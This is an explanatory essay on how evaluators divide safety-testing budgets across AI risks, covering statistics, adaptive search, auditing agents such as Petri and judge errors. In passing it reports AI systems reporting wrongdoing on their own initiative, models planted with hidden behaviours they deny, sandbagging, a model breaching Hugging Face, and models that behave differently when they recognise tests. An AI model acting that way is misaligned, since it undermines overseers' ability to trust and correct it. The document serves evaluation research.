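The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July concerns catastrophic risks "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". Its thresholds cover help with known chemical and biological weapons, help with new ones, sabotage by AI systems in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research. None is specific to cyberattacks, which are one of the three categories OpenAI tracks. The two companies therefore list different risks, although both focus on the most severe ones.

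Google DeepMind (2025) likewise aims to address risks in proportion to their severity. Its framework originally centred on "Critical Capability Levels", at which a model could pose severe risks without further safeguards. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside summary of the 2026 update, the company has added lower "Tracked Capability Levels". A model that reaches one receives a proportionate assessment before it becomes critically dangerous.

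The EU's code of practice requires companies that sign it to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Companies must also look for other risks to society, considering, for example, how fast a harm would develop and how hard it would be to reverse.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company complies with the code and with a Californian law. It covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. That threshold is far lower than the thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in the company's own framework, so which risks count as severe depends partly on whose definition is used. OpenAI estimates probability and severity for three of the four risks but is still developing its approach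 to the fourth, manipulation. It considers many manipulation risks easier to address by monitoring a model after release than by testing it beforehand.

Companies choose what to test only partly by expected harm. Anthropic's threshold for automated research applies to several fields, including energy, robotics and weapons, but for now the company tests only AI research, partly because faster AI research could quickly bring on all the other threats and partly because it is "more tractable to assess". The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects that OpenAI's approach covers only specific, named and measurable dangers. A severe risk that nobody can yet measure fails OpenAI's second criterion, which requires risks to be measurable.

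OpenAI partly addresses this with a separate list of "Research Categories", for which it develops tests and studies how harm might occur. These include a model deliberately underperforming in evaluations or trying to undermine its own safeguards. Requiring risks to be measurable is a reasonable way to divide up a testing budget, because a test that can't detect a problem is wasted however severe the problem is. But the risks this requirement excludes are not necessarily smaller.

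### Dividing tests to get an accurate estimate

Once evaluators have selected the risks, they still have to decide how many tests each should get. This has an exact answer if the aim is to estimate an overall failure rate as accurately as possible. The statistician Jerzy Neyman published it in 1934 for sample surveys.

Suppose 90% of a model's use is routine and 10% is difficult. The model fails 1% of the time in routine use and 30% of the time in difficult use, so its overall failure rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 30% = 3.9%. An evaluator who doesn't know this runs *n*₁ routine tests and *n*₂ difficult ones, then combines the results using the weights *w*₁ = 0.9 and *w*₂ = 0.1. The variance of the estimate, which measures how far it tends to stray from the truth, is

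variance = *w*₁²*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *w*₂²*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two failure probabilities. One more test of either kind reduces the variance by about *w*²*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*². If that reduction is larger for difficult tests than for routine ones, the evaluator should swap a routine test for a difficult one, and keep swapping until the two reductions are equal. At that point the number of tests of each kind is proportional to

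*w* × √(*p*(1 − *p*))

This rule, called Neyman allocation, gives 0.9 × √(0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 0.090 for routine use and 0.1 × √(0.30 × 0.70) ≈ 0.046 for difficult use, so about 66% of the tests go to routine use and 34% to difficult use. Difficult use gets more than its 10% share because its results are harder to predict, and an evaluator learns little from a test that almost always passes.

With 1,000 tests, Neyman allocation gives a standard error of 0.43 percentage points. Splitting the tests equally gives 0.45, and following the operational profile, with 900 routine tests and 100 difficult ones, gives 0.55. To match the standard error of Neyman allocation, the equal split would need about 1,100 tests and the operational profile about 1,630.

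The same rule can be used to estimate expected harm if the weight is exposure multiplied by severity. In the earlier example, an assistant's file deletions caused five times as much harm as its overconfident advice. But Neyman allocation gives file deletions 96% of the tests, about 23 times as many as overconfident advice, because a rare and severe failure contributes most of the uncertainty about total harm.

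The rule requires the failure probabilities, which the tests are meant to estimate. Evaluators can get a first estimate from a small pilot. If the pilot shows no failures, they should use an upper bound instead of zero, since a probability of zero would mean no further tests of that behaviour. Because of the square root, overestimating a small failure probability by a factor of 100 increases that behaviour's tests, relative to the others, by a factor of only about ten, whereas overestimating its severity by the same factor increases them by the full factor of 100.

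### Dividing tests to make a better decision

Decision theorists measure the value of information by how much they expect it to improve the decision that follows. By this measure, even an accurate estimate has little value if it doesn't change what anyone does.

Suppose that releasing a flawed model causes a loss of 100 and holding a model back causes a loss of 10, in any unit. A test catches 60% of flaws and never gives a false alarm. If the evaluator estimates before testing that the chance of a flaw is 5%, releasing without a test has an expected loss of 5, which is less than the loss of 10 from holding back.

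There is a 3% chance that the test catches a flaw and the company holds the model back, which adds 0.03 × 10 = 0.3 to the expected loss. There is a 2% chance that the test misses a flaw and the company releases the model, which adds 0.02 × 100 = 2. The test lowers the expected loss from 5 to 2.3, so it is worth 2.7.

If the prior chance of a flaw is 20%, releasing without a test would lose 20 on average, so the company would hold the model back and lose 10. With the test, there is a 12% chance of catching a flaw and holding the model back, which adds 1.2 to the expected loss, and an 8% chance of missing a flaw and releasing the model, which adds 8. After a clean result the chance of a flaw is still about 9%, just low enough to make release worthwhile. The test reduces the expected loss from 10 to 9.2, so it is worth only 0.8.

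| Prior chance of a flaw | Cheaper choice without a test | Expected cost without a test | Expected cost with a test | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Release | 1 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| 5% | Release | 5 | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| 10% | Either | 10 | 4.6 | 5.4 |
| 20% | Hold back | 10 | 9.2 | 0.8 |
| 25% | Hold back | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The test is most valuable at 10%, where the company is indifferent between releasing the model and holding it back. Above about 22%, the company would hold the model back even after a clean result, so the test can't affect the decision. The behaviour with the highest expected harm is therefore not always the one most worth testing.

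The worst risks can still deserve testing. The test is worth so little at a prior of 20% partly because it misses 40% of flaws. If it caught 95%, it would be worth 7.1 at a prior of 20% and 4.3 at 5%, so the riskier behaviour would again be the better one to test. The example also leaves out repairs. A developer who can fix a flaw after finding it has a reason to test even a model that nobody would release in its current state.

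Companies sometimes take precautions without waiting for proof. OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it couldn't rule out that they had. Once the stricter safeguards are in place, another test is useful for the decision about safeguards only if it could show that the model falls short of the threshold.

### When the hardest tests are the first to go

Tests for the most dangerous capabilities are often long and expensive, so an evaluator short of money may be tempted to drop them. *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* (Bova, 2025) simulates the effects of dropping them.

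The simulation measures capability by METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Bova projected the horizon from 2025 to 2030, assuming it would keep doubling about every seven months, in line with the trend at the time. In METR's data, doubling the length of a task roughly doubled the cost of running it. A full evaluation included tasks ranging from those the model would complete 90% of the time to those it would complete 10% of the time. When the budget couldn't cover all of them, the evaluator removed the hardest tasks first.

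Bova then compared two ways of deciding whether a model had reached a danger threshold, a time horizon of about two weeks. The first was a severity-weighted score that adds up the success rates at each level of difficulty, giving harder levels more weight. The second was METR's method of fitting a logistic (S-shaped) curve to show how success falls as tasks get longer, then reading the time horizon from that curve.

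The weighted score and the logistic method both worked well with nearly the full budget. With less, the weighted score detected dangerous models late and was more likely not to detect them at all by 2030. The logistic method still detected them at about the right time on a much smaller budget.

An invented example with five levels of difficulty, weighted 1 to 5, shows why. A model exactly at the danger threshold succeeds on 98%, 94%, 80%, 50% and 20% of the tasks at the five levels. Its weighted score is

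0.98 × 1 + 0.94 × 2 + 0.80 × 3 + 0.50 × 4 + 0.20 × 5 ≈ 8.3

so the evaluator sets the alarm at 8.3. If the budget no longer covers level 5, the same model scores only 7.3. It would have to improve to about 99%, 97%, 89% and 67% on the remaining levels to set off the alarm. If the tasks at each level take four times as long as those at the level below, that improvement amounts to a doubling of the time horizon, or a delay of seven months on Bova's assumption. If level 4 goes too, even a perfect model scores only 6, and the alarm can never sound.

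The model's odds of success are about 64 to 1 at level 1, 16 to 1 at level 2 and 4 to 1 at level 3, falling fourfold each time. The logistic curve extends this pattern to give even odds at level 4, which is the danger threshold, although no tasks were run at level 4 or 5.

The simulation favours the logistic method because Bova generated the models' results from logistic curves. All the curves had the same slope, although the slopes in the real data varied considerably. The method could give wrong estimates for a real model whose abilities dropped or jumped suddenly on longer tasks. A curve can also only fill gaps between tasks of the same kind. Results on short hacking tasks may help to predict results on long ones, but they don't show whether a model would deceive its user.

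The finding about weighted scores doesn't depend on these assumptions. If an evaluator drops the most heavily weighted tests but keeps the same threshold, the score falls even though the model is just as dangerous. Evaluators who have to drop these tests should at least recalculate the threshold.

### When severity scores are guesses

The main objection to risk weighting is that nobody can reliably estimate how much harm a new kind of failure would do. Expert surveys are one way to attempt an estimate. MIT's *AI Priority Risk View* presents ratings of many AI risks on a scale of 1 to 5, first assuming business as usual and then assuming practical precautions. By default it ranks the risks by the share of experts who chose "Catastrophic", but it can also show the mean score or the full spread of answers.

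Ranking risks by the share of experts who chose "Catastrophic" can give a different order from ranking them by mean score. Suppose 30% of experts give one risk a 5, for "Catastrophic", and the other 70% give it a 1, while all of them give another risk a 3. The disputed risk ranks first by share but second by mean, with 2.2 against 3. If each step on the scale stood for ten times as much harm, the disputed risk would be about 30 times as bad as the other on average. An evaluator who multiplies probabilities by scores of 1 to 5 assumes that the worst outcome is only five times as bad as the mildest. The mental health benchmark avoided this assumption by asking experts to convert a clinical scale of 0 to 3 into weights of 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1.

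Experts can disagree even on narrower questions. In *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025) scored the ways benchmarks can mislead their users, multiplying severity by likelihood. Five team members separately judged which of 196 safeguards one benchmark had in place. All five agreed on 117, and their overall agreement was moderate (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.53, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). They were judging a published benchmark that anyone could look up, so agreement about the severity of an attack that has never happened may well be lower.

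Estimates in dollars can be just as uncertain. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* estimates what copyright failures by GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, would cost a medium-sized platform. It multiplies 3.6 million queries a year by the 1% that try to get round the safeguards, a 0.6% failure rate, a 0.2% chance of legal action and an average loss of about $32,000, which gives around $14,000 a year. Replacing the average loss with the paper's high-severity figure of $2.9 million raises the estimate to about $1.25 million for the same model behaviour.

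Underestimating a risk can also stop people from looking for it. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring was not running on the model that broke into Hugging Face. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. Monitoring differs from testing, but an evaluator who runs few tests for a risk because it seems minor could make the same mistake.

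Supporters of risk weighting can reply that evaluators only need scores good enough to rank the main options. A sensitivity analysis checks how wrong an estimate would have to be to change the plan. In the assistant example, the $50,000 estimate for the cost of a deletion might be badly wrong, but Neyman allocation would still give deletions more tests than overconfident advice as long as a deletion cost more than about $2,200. An evaluator who is confident that the true cost is between $5,000 and $500,000 can go ahead without an exact figure, because deletions would get at least 69% of the tests across that range.

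If the testing plan changes depending on which value in an estimate's range is used, the evaluator knows to improve that estimate first. Asking experts for a range also preserves disagreement that an average would hide. Some harms may have no typical size, which makes even a wide range hard to justify.

Evaluators can also build caution into the scores. McGregor and colleagues assume that every problem will occur, and lower its estimated likelihood only when there is a safeguard against it. The review of 210 benchmarks suggests borrowing safety margins from engineering, where designers multiply the expected load by a fixed factor to allow for what they don't know. But if every behaviour gets the same factor, their relative weights stay the same, and so does the division of tests. A margin affects the allocation only if it is larger for less certain risks.

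Minimum quotas protect against missing a severe behaviour that everyone has scored as minor. The evaluator reserves some tests for every behaviour on the list and distributes the rest by risk. The loss of accuracy can be very small. With 1,000 tests of the assistant, Neyman allocation assigns only 42 to overconfident advice. Raising that to 100 increases the standard error of the harm estimate by about 2%, and raising it to 200 increases it by 7.5%.

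Quotas require many runs when the list is long. Ten tests for each of the 314 risks in the original AIR list would take 3,140 runs. These would catch a common failure that the experts had underrated, but probably not a rare one. The scores also change only if someone revises them, which matters for methods that use earlier results and impact scores to choose the next test. A surprising failure in a quota test is a good reason to revise the estimated failure probability, but the evaluator still has to judge separately how much harm the failure would do.

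## The case for letting results choose the next test

Supporters of adaptive allocation, which means choosing each test based on earlier results, argue that evaluators who follow a fixed plan keep spending their budget on tests whose answers are already clear.

Suppose an evaluator plans ten tests for each of 100 behaviours. The model fails half the tests for 40 of the behaviours and none for the other 60. If the evaluator only wants to know which behaviours the model can fail on, they can stop testing each behaviour after its first failure, which takes about two tests to appear for the 40 unsafe behaviours. This reduces the tests for those behaviours from 400 to about 80 and still identifies all 40. The evaluator can then give the 320 saved tests to the other 60 behaviours, about five more each, which lowers the upper bound on their failure probability from 26% to 18%.

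The savings can be much larger when the question is simple, such as which of many candidates does best on a benchmark. *Efficient Cost-Aware LLM Evaluation via Bayesian Bandit Gittins Indices* (2026) describes a method for answering this question that typically stops after spending 1–10% of the cost of testing everything. Finding failures is harder because a behaviour with no failures so far may still be dangerous, so evaluators can't drop it as safely as they can drop a candidate that is clearly behind.

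### Choosing among fixed scenarios

In the simpler form of adaptive testing, the evaluator has a set of scenarios and decides after each run which one to run next. Running the scenario that has failed most often exploits what the evaluator already knows, but it neglects scenarios that might turn out to be worse. Mathematicians call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler choosing between slot machines whose payouts are unknown. Thompson sampling, which William R. Thompson proposed in 1933, is one of the oldest solutions. Applied to safety tests, it works like this:

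1. Give each scenario a Beta distribution, a curve showing how plausible each failure probability from 0 to 1 is. An untested scenario starts with Beta(1, 1), which is flat, so every probability is equally plausible.
2. Draw one random value from each scenario's distribution.
3. Multiply each value by the scenario's impact score, a rating of severity that the evaluator fixes in advance.
4. Run the scenario with the largest product.
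5. Update that scenario's distribution by adding 1 to the first number if the run failed, or to the second if it was clean. Then return to step 2.

The average of Beta(*a*, *b*) is *a*/(*a* + *b*), and the curve narrows as results accumulate. In this invented example, an evaluator is testing an airline's booking assistant.

| Scenario | Impact | Failures so far | Distribution | Random draw | Impact × draw |
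|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund a payment | 5 | 0 of 8 | Beta(1, 9) | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| Cancel a ticket | 5 | Untested | Beta(1, 1) | 0.58 | 2.90 |
| Change a booking | 4 | 2 of 4 | Beta(3, 3) | 0.41 | 1.64 |
| Look up a flight | 1 | 3 of 4 | Beta(4, 2) | 0.72 | 0.72 |

The evaluator runs the cancellation next. If it fails, its distribution becomes Beta(2, 1), with an average of 0.67, and the evaluator will probably choose it again soon. If it passes, the average falls to 0.33. Looking up a flight has failed most often but has little impact, so the evaluator rarely chooses it.

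Because the draw is random, neglected scenarios can still be selected. If all *n* tests of a scenario were clean, the probability of drawing a value above *x* is (1 − *x*)ⁿ⁺¹. The refund scenario, with eight clean tests, would draw a value above 0.3 about 4% of the time. After 20 clean tests, that falls to 0.06%. Exploration therefore declines as the evidence grows, but it never stops completely.

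Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026), in *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, tested this on 70 airline scenarios with 824 recorded trials of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. They gave a scenario an impact score of 5 if it involved an irreversible action, 3 or 4 if it involved other changes, and 1 if the agent only had to look something up. They then replayed the recorded trials 30 times in different orders, letting each method choose which scenario to draw from next. A method's total score is the sum of the impact scores of all the failures it found. The table shows each total as a share of the best possible one.

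| Method | 50 trials | 300 trials | 700 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform testing | 24.9% | 37.0% | 81.2% |
| Highest failure rate so far | 66.5% | 70.4% | 99.9% |
| Simple risk-aware rule | 82.1% | 82.5% | 99.9% |
| Thompson sampling | 81.8% | 90.3% | 99.7% |
| Thompson sampling with scenario features | 86.1% | 90.1% | 99.7% |

The risk-aware rule multiplies each scenario's impact by its failure rate so far and tests the scenario with the highest result, but in one trial out of ten it picks a scenario at random. With 50 trials, it did as well as ordinary Thompson sampling. The version of Thompson sampling that reached 86.1% also used features of each scenario, such as whether it involved a payment, to predict failures in scenarios it had not yet tried. With 300 trials, those features no longer helped, but both versions of Thompson sampling beat the risk-aware rule. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury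 attribute this to the rule's fixed rate of random trials, which does not fall as evidence accumulates.

However, the score counts repeat failures, so one cancellation scenario that fails ten times adds as much as ten that fail once each. The study's cost figures imply about 22 failures in 50 trials for uniform testing and about 44 for Thompson sampling with features. Uniform testing ran 50 different scenarios once each, so its 22 failures came from 22 different scenarios, but Thompson sampling could have got its 44 from fewer. The study therefore shows that adaptive allocation produces more harmful failures per trial, but it doesn't measure how many of them are distinct.

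Failures were also common, occurring in over 40% of trials under uniform testing. Thompson sampling relies on differences in results between scenarios. If every scenario failed about once in 1,000 runs, 50 trials would usually produce no failures, and so no differences to learn from. The choice of tests would then depend almost entirely on the impact scores and scenario features, much as it does in risk-weighted allocation.

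### Retesting prompts that look clean

When failures are rare, many prompts pass every test, and an evaluator has no obvious way to choose between them. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, examined whether results on other prompts could guide that choice. They ran the 5,694 prompts of AIR-Bench, a benchmark built from government rules and company policies, five times each on two small models. In a separate run, they collected 150 responses to every prompt.

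Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B gave unsafe responses at almost the same rate in both runs, 7.50% with five responses per prompt and 7.54% with 150. But the number of prompts that produced at least one unsafe response rose from 771 to 1,554. Of the 4,923 prompts that produced none in the first run, 790 produced at least one in the second. Five responses per prompt were enough to estimate the overall rate, but they missed about half the prompts that could produce an unsafe response.

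Broadwater and Broadwater then used only the first run's results to train a statistical model that predicts failures from the wording and meaning of prompts, and ranked the clean prompts by predicted risk. For Qwen, the top tenth contained 25.4% of the hidden failures (clean prompts that later failed), compared with the 10% expected from a random tenth. For Google's Gemma 3n, it contained 18.7%. A much simpler method, which ranked clean prompts by their similarity to the five closest prompts that had already failed, did nearly as well for Qwen, with about 24%.

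A random tenth of the prompts is a weak baseline, though. Running 150 more responses on a tenth of the prompts takes as many responses as running 15 more on all of them. If each hidden failure had a 2% chance of appearing in any one response, 15 more responses per prompt would reveal about 27% of the failures that 150 would, slightly more than the ranking found. If the chance were 0.5%, the figure would be only about 14%. The ranking is therefore most useful for rarer failures. An evaluator could improve on both plans by moving on from a prompt as soon as it produces a failure.

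Some of the hidden failures may also be mistakes by the AI judge. One of the researchers scored 200 responses without seeing the judge's labels and agreed with the judge on 80% of them. Even a judge that wrongly flagged only one safe response in 1,000 would have a 14% chance of flagging at least one of 150 safe responses to the same prompt. The judge must have done better than that on Gemma, since only 3.8% of Gemma's clean prompts later appeared to fail, but the study doesn't establish how many of the hidden failures were real.

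### Auditing agents

Evaluators can use a ranking only to choose among prompts already written. In the more ambitious form of adaptive testing, an AI agent writes new tests as it goes. Petri, the tool recommended earlier for finding behaviours before Bloom measures them, is the best-known example.

A researcher gives Petri a seed instruction, a short description of a situation or behaviour to investigate. An AI model called the auditor plans an approach and then simulates everything the target model encounters. It can write the target's instructions, send messages as a user, invent tools and their results, and rewind the conversation when something looks suspicious. A third model, the judge, scores the finished transcript on qualities such as deception and flattery, and people read the most worrying ones.

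Anthropic released Petri in October 2025 with 111 seed instructions and tried it on 14 models. In several audits, models placed inside fictional companies tried to report wrongdoing to outsiders. The researchers then varied the situation to find out why. Models were less likely to report if the company's leaders were not involved, or if their instructions gave them less freedom to act. Some still reported wrongdoing that was explicitly harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets. A fixed set of tests could have revealed that models report wrongdoing, but its designers would have had little reason to include the sugar case before seeing that result.

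The auditor's search still depends heavily on the seeds it starts from. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 seeds for situations such as several AI agents colluding, bringing the total to 181. Anthropic says the original 111 were too few to explore many unusual cases. Later in 2026, Anthropic handed Petri's development to the nonprofit Meridian Labs and connected the tool to Bloom. The current version has more than 170 built-in seeds, according to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*.

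Nobody knows how many bad behaviours a real model has, so an audit that finds three could have found nearly all of them or very few. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by planting behaviours in models and checking whether an auditing agent could find them. They trained 56 versions of the same open model to have one of 14 hidden behaviours each, such as a secret political loyalty, and not to admit it when asked. An agent separate from Petri then investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. It could make up to ten final guesses per investigation, which counted as successful if any guess described the hidden behaviour.

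Using only ordinary conversation, the agent succeeded about 37% of the time. It easily found behaviours that appeared in nearly every reply, such as flattery, but often missed those that appeared only in a particular context. One model gave only positive, enthusiastic feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everyone else, so an agent that never mentioned Anthropic would see nothing unusual.

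The best tools raised the success rate above 50%. They used another AI model to write a varied batch of prompts, ran them all on the target and returned the results to the agent. Left to itself, the agent often used a helpful tool only five to ten times before going back to ordinary conversation. These results suggest that auditing agents benefit from some of the breadth that supporters of coverage recommend. The agent also often failed when there was definitely something to find, even with ten guesses, which limits what a clean audit can show.

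ProbeLLM builds breadth into the search. As Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeLLM*, describe it, the system alternates between a broad search, which writes questions on topics it has not yet tried, and a local search, which makes small changes to questions it has already asked. It chooses between them with a rule that adds a bonus for uncertainty to the failure rate so far:

score = failure rate + β × √(ln *N* / *n*)

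Here *N* is the total number of tests, *n* is the number using that kind of search, and β controls how much the system explores. Suppose β is 0.5, and local search has found failures in 36 of 90 tests (40%) while broad search has found them in 2 of 10 (20%). Local search scores 0.40 + 0.11 = 0.51 and broad search scores 0.20 + 0.34 = 0.54, so the system searches broadly next, despite the lower failure rate. If that test finds no failure, broad search's score drops to just under 0.51, and the system returns to local search.

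In experiments on 12 models and five benchmarks, the share of broad searches ranged from 27% to 82%. ProbeLLM also found more kinds of mistake than the original benchmarks. For Llama 3.1 8B, about 240 failures from the benchmarks formed four clusters of similar mistakes, while about the same number from ProbeLLM formed 19. The tests covered knowledge, reasoning and coding questions with answers that a program or another model could check. Deciding whether an agent has deceived someone is harder, so ProbeLLM might work less well on safety behaviours.

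### When search settles on familiar failures

A search that rewards failures tends to keep returning to those it has already found. In Thompson sampling, a scenario with an impact of 5 that fails 90% of the time has an expected reward of about 4.5 per run, so the evaluator would keep running it long after learning that it fails. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same problem in automated attacks on models, where a single score for harmfulness can repeatedly select one effective family of attacks.

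For fixed scenarios, the evaluator can easily correct this by counting only the first failure of each scenario, or the first few if one might be an accident, and then moving on. The search then has diminishing returns, and the theory of adaptive submodularity gives the conditions under which choosing the best next test comes with a guarantee.

In open-ended search, someone has to decide what counts as a new failure. Researchers tried several answers in 2023 and 2024. Curiosity-driven methods gave an attacking model extra reward for prompts unlike its earlier ones. Methods based on Bayesian optimisation fitted a statistical model to the results so far and used it to choose prompts that were likely to cause failures or whose outcomes were uncertain. Rainbow Teaming adapted quality-diversity search from evolutionary computing. It sorts attacks into a grid, for example by kind of harm and style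 of persuasion, and keeps the most effective one in each cell, so a highly effective attack can replace only others in the same cell.

Current tools build on these methods. *ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses a statistical model to predict which questions the tested model will fail, then has a second AI model write new questions that target the same weakness. When given failed problems about counting apples, the second model tended to write more apple-counting problems. ProEval therefore uses a bandit rule to choose the topic separately and tells the second model to target the same weakness within that topic. In tests on reasoning problems, ProEval's questions caused failures two to five times as often as questions generated in other ways, and the failures were more varied. *Manifold of Failure* (2026) goes further and uses quality-diversity search to map where a model fails,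 instead of looking for the single worst attack.

Like the lists used for coverage, a grid of harms and styles can still miss something that nobody included in it. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* tries to avoid this by grouping attacks by similar wording instead of using a grid. But attacks that exploit the same weakness may be worded differently, and a group of similarly worded attacks may exploit several weaknesses. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) argues for tracking how attacks are distributed as well as how often they succeed, which would at least show when a search was narrowing.

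An adaptive search can also stop testing a behaviour too early. If the model fails 10% of the tests for a severe behaviour, it has a 35% chance of passing the first ten, and the search may then switch to other behaviours. An exploration quota, like the minimum quotas in risk-weighted testing, reduces this risk by reserving some tests regardless of earlier results. With 1,000 tests and 100 behaviours, a quota of 200 spread evenly would add only two tests for this behaviour, giving a 19% chance of seeing it fail. If the evaluator instead split the quota among the ten most severe behaviours, including this one, each would get 20 more tests and the chance would rise to 88%. A quota therefore works better when it is allocated by risk weight, provided that the weights are right.

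### Frequencies from an adaptive search

When tests are steered towards failure, the measured failure rate applies only to those tests and can be far from the true rate. In the earlier example of routine and difficult use, the model failed 1% of routine tests and 30% of difficult ones, and 3.9% overall. An adaptive search might put 900 of its 1,000 tests into difficult use. The model would then fail about 27% of all 1,000 tests, roughly seven times the true rate.

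An evaluator who knows how common each kind of use is can correct for the mix by weighting the two rates accordingly. But the rates themselves can also be wrong when earlier results determine how many tests each scenario gets. Suppose an evaluator tests a scenario once and repeats the test once only if the model fails. If the true failure probability is 50%, the recorded rate will be 0% half of the time, 50% a quarter of the time and 100% a quarter of the time, which averages 37.5%. The average is too low because scenarios that the model passes by chance are never retested. If the evaluator instead keeps testing until the first failure, the average recorded rate for the same scenario is too high, at about 69%.

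Statisticians can often correct for uneven selection by weighting each result by one divided by its chance of selection. If a question was a tenth as likely to be chosen as the others, its result counts ten times as much. Active testing usually uses this correction. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) describes active testing as carefully choosing which questions to label so that they do better than a random sample of the same size.

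The large weights can cause problems. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a smaller model to predict which questions a larger one would find hard. When the smaller model was confident about a question that the larger one found hard, that question was unlikely to be chosen, but if it was chosen, its result received a very large weight. On all four benchmarks, the weighted estimates were no more accurate than estimates from random samples.

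They did better by sorting the questions into five groups, according to how much the smaller model's answers varied over ten attempts. They used Neyman allocation to decide how many questions to take from each group, then picked those questions at random. This reduced the average squared error by up to 28% and saved about 23% of the labelling on average. The estimate is unbiased because the sampling plan is based on the smaller model's answers and fixed before anyone sees the larger model's results. The benchmarks tested knowledge and reasoning, and failures much rarer than wrong answers could be harder to predict this way.

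Evaluators can also estimate the results of tests that nobody has run. Huang and colleagues report that ProEval, using results from other models, needed 8 to 65 times fewer samples than competing methods to get within one percentage point of the true error rate. But using results from a model that behaved differently could increase the error up to 100 times. The approach is therefore riskiest when a new model behaves unlike its predecessors, which is also when evaluators most need a reliable estimate.

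None of these corrections works for an auditing agent that invents scenarios, because nobody knows how often real use would produce them. Anthropic warns that Petri's scores are mainly useful for comparing models, because their absolute size depends on how many seeds could bring out each behaviour, which is "largely arbitrary". Repeating one seed doesn't give a clean estimate either. *Improving Petri scheming audits with environment blueprints* found that the auditor reinvented the files, tools and task each time, so five repeats were more like five different audits on one topic. Writing a detailed plan of the setting in advance made the repeats comparable.

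The most reliable solution is to separate search from measurement, as in the pairing of Petri and Bloom described earlier, and use a fresh sample to measure what the search has found. The sample must follow a fixed plan and exclude the tests that led to the discovery. A random exploration quota can provide part of that sample, so its tests are useful even when they find nothing new.

### When the judge is wrong

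An adaptive search uses its judge's scores to choose the next test, so the judge's mistakes affect what it tests. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 30% of safe records in scenarios that involve fiction, but only 1% in most others. A fixed plan sets the number of fiction scenarios in advance, which limits the false alarms they can produce. An adaptive search would run more and more fiction scenarios because they seem to produce failures, and most of the failures it finds could be false.

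The auditor can also create the behaviour it is looking for. The blueprint study ran 160 audits of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview for sabotage in coding tasks, half with Petri's usual short seeds and half with detailed plans. It found no clear case of sabotage, but the records the judges flagged took a lot of work to check. In many of the flagged records from the short seeds, the auditor had nudged the model towards sabotage. The detailed plans told the auditor not to do this. It sometimes did so anyway, but the flagged records from these audits more often showed choices the model had made on its own.

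*LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) addresses the part of the problem caused by random variation. An AI judge may give the same record different scores each time, so evaluators often ask it several times and average the scores. The paper's method makes most of its repeat calls on the records whose scores vary. If one record gets 2, 2 and 2 and another gets 2, 8 and 5, the next call goes to the second. On two datasets of human feedback, this method estimated the scores more accurately than dividing the same number of calls equally among the records.

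Repeated calls don't help if the judge makes the same mistake every time. To catch such mistakes, people have to check a sample of its decisions, including some records that it passed. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, found that a judge scoring one quality at a time agreed with human labels better than Petri's default judge, which scores every quality in one call. Scoring qualities separately takes more calls per record, so the same budget covers fewer records.

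### Tests that developers and models recognise

Anyone can read Petri's built-in seeds, including the developers whose models it tests. A developer could, perhaps unintentionally, train a model to behave well in those situations without making it safer in others. Adaptive tests are harder to prepare for than fixed questions because the auditor writes a different conversation each time, but the starting points are still predictable.

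Evaluators can check for this with held-out tests, which they keep private. The simplest way is to write one set of scenarios, divide it at random and publish half. If a model fails 3 of 300 public tests and 18 of 300 private ones, the likely cause is preparation for the public tests, since neither chance nor a harder private half explains the gap well. However, a developer that runs the model on its own computers can usually record every query, including the private scenarios, so the evaluator may be able to rely on a held-out test only once.

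Evaluators can also draw tests at random from a much larger collection. If a developer had prepared a model for 500 of 10,000 scenarios, a random selection of 200 would include about ten of those 500. To improve the result significantly, the developer would have to improve the model's behaviour across most of the collection, which is what the evaluator wants anyway.

Neither precaution helps if the model recognises that it is in a test. Ahlqvist and colleagues cite earlier work in which some models said they suspected a test in 17–21% of audits. Such a model may behave better than it would in real use, which would make a clean result misleading. It may also behave worse, for example by playing along with a story it doesn't believe.

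Several groups are trying to make audits more realistic. Petri 2.0 added more believable seeds and a check that makes the auditor rewrite implausible actions. Together, these reduced signs of test awareness in Claude models by a median of 47.3%. They also made the opportunities to misbehave less obvious, and some models missed them, which evaluators could mistake for good behaviour.

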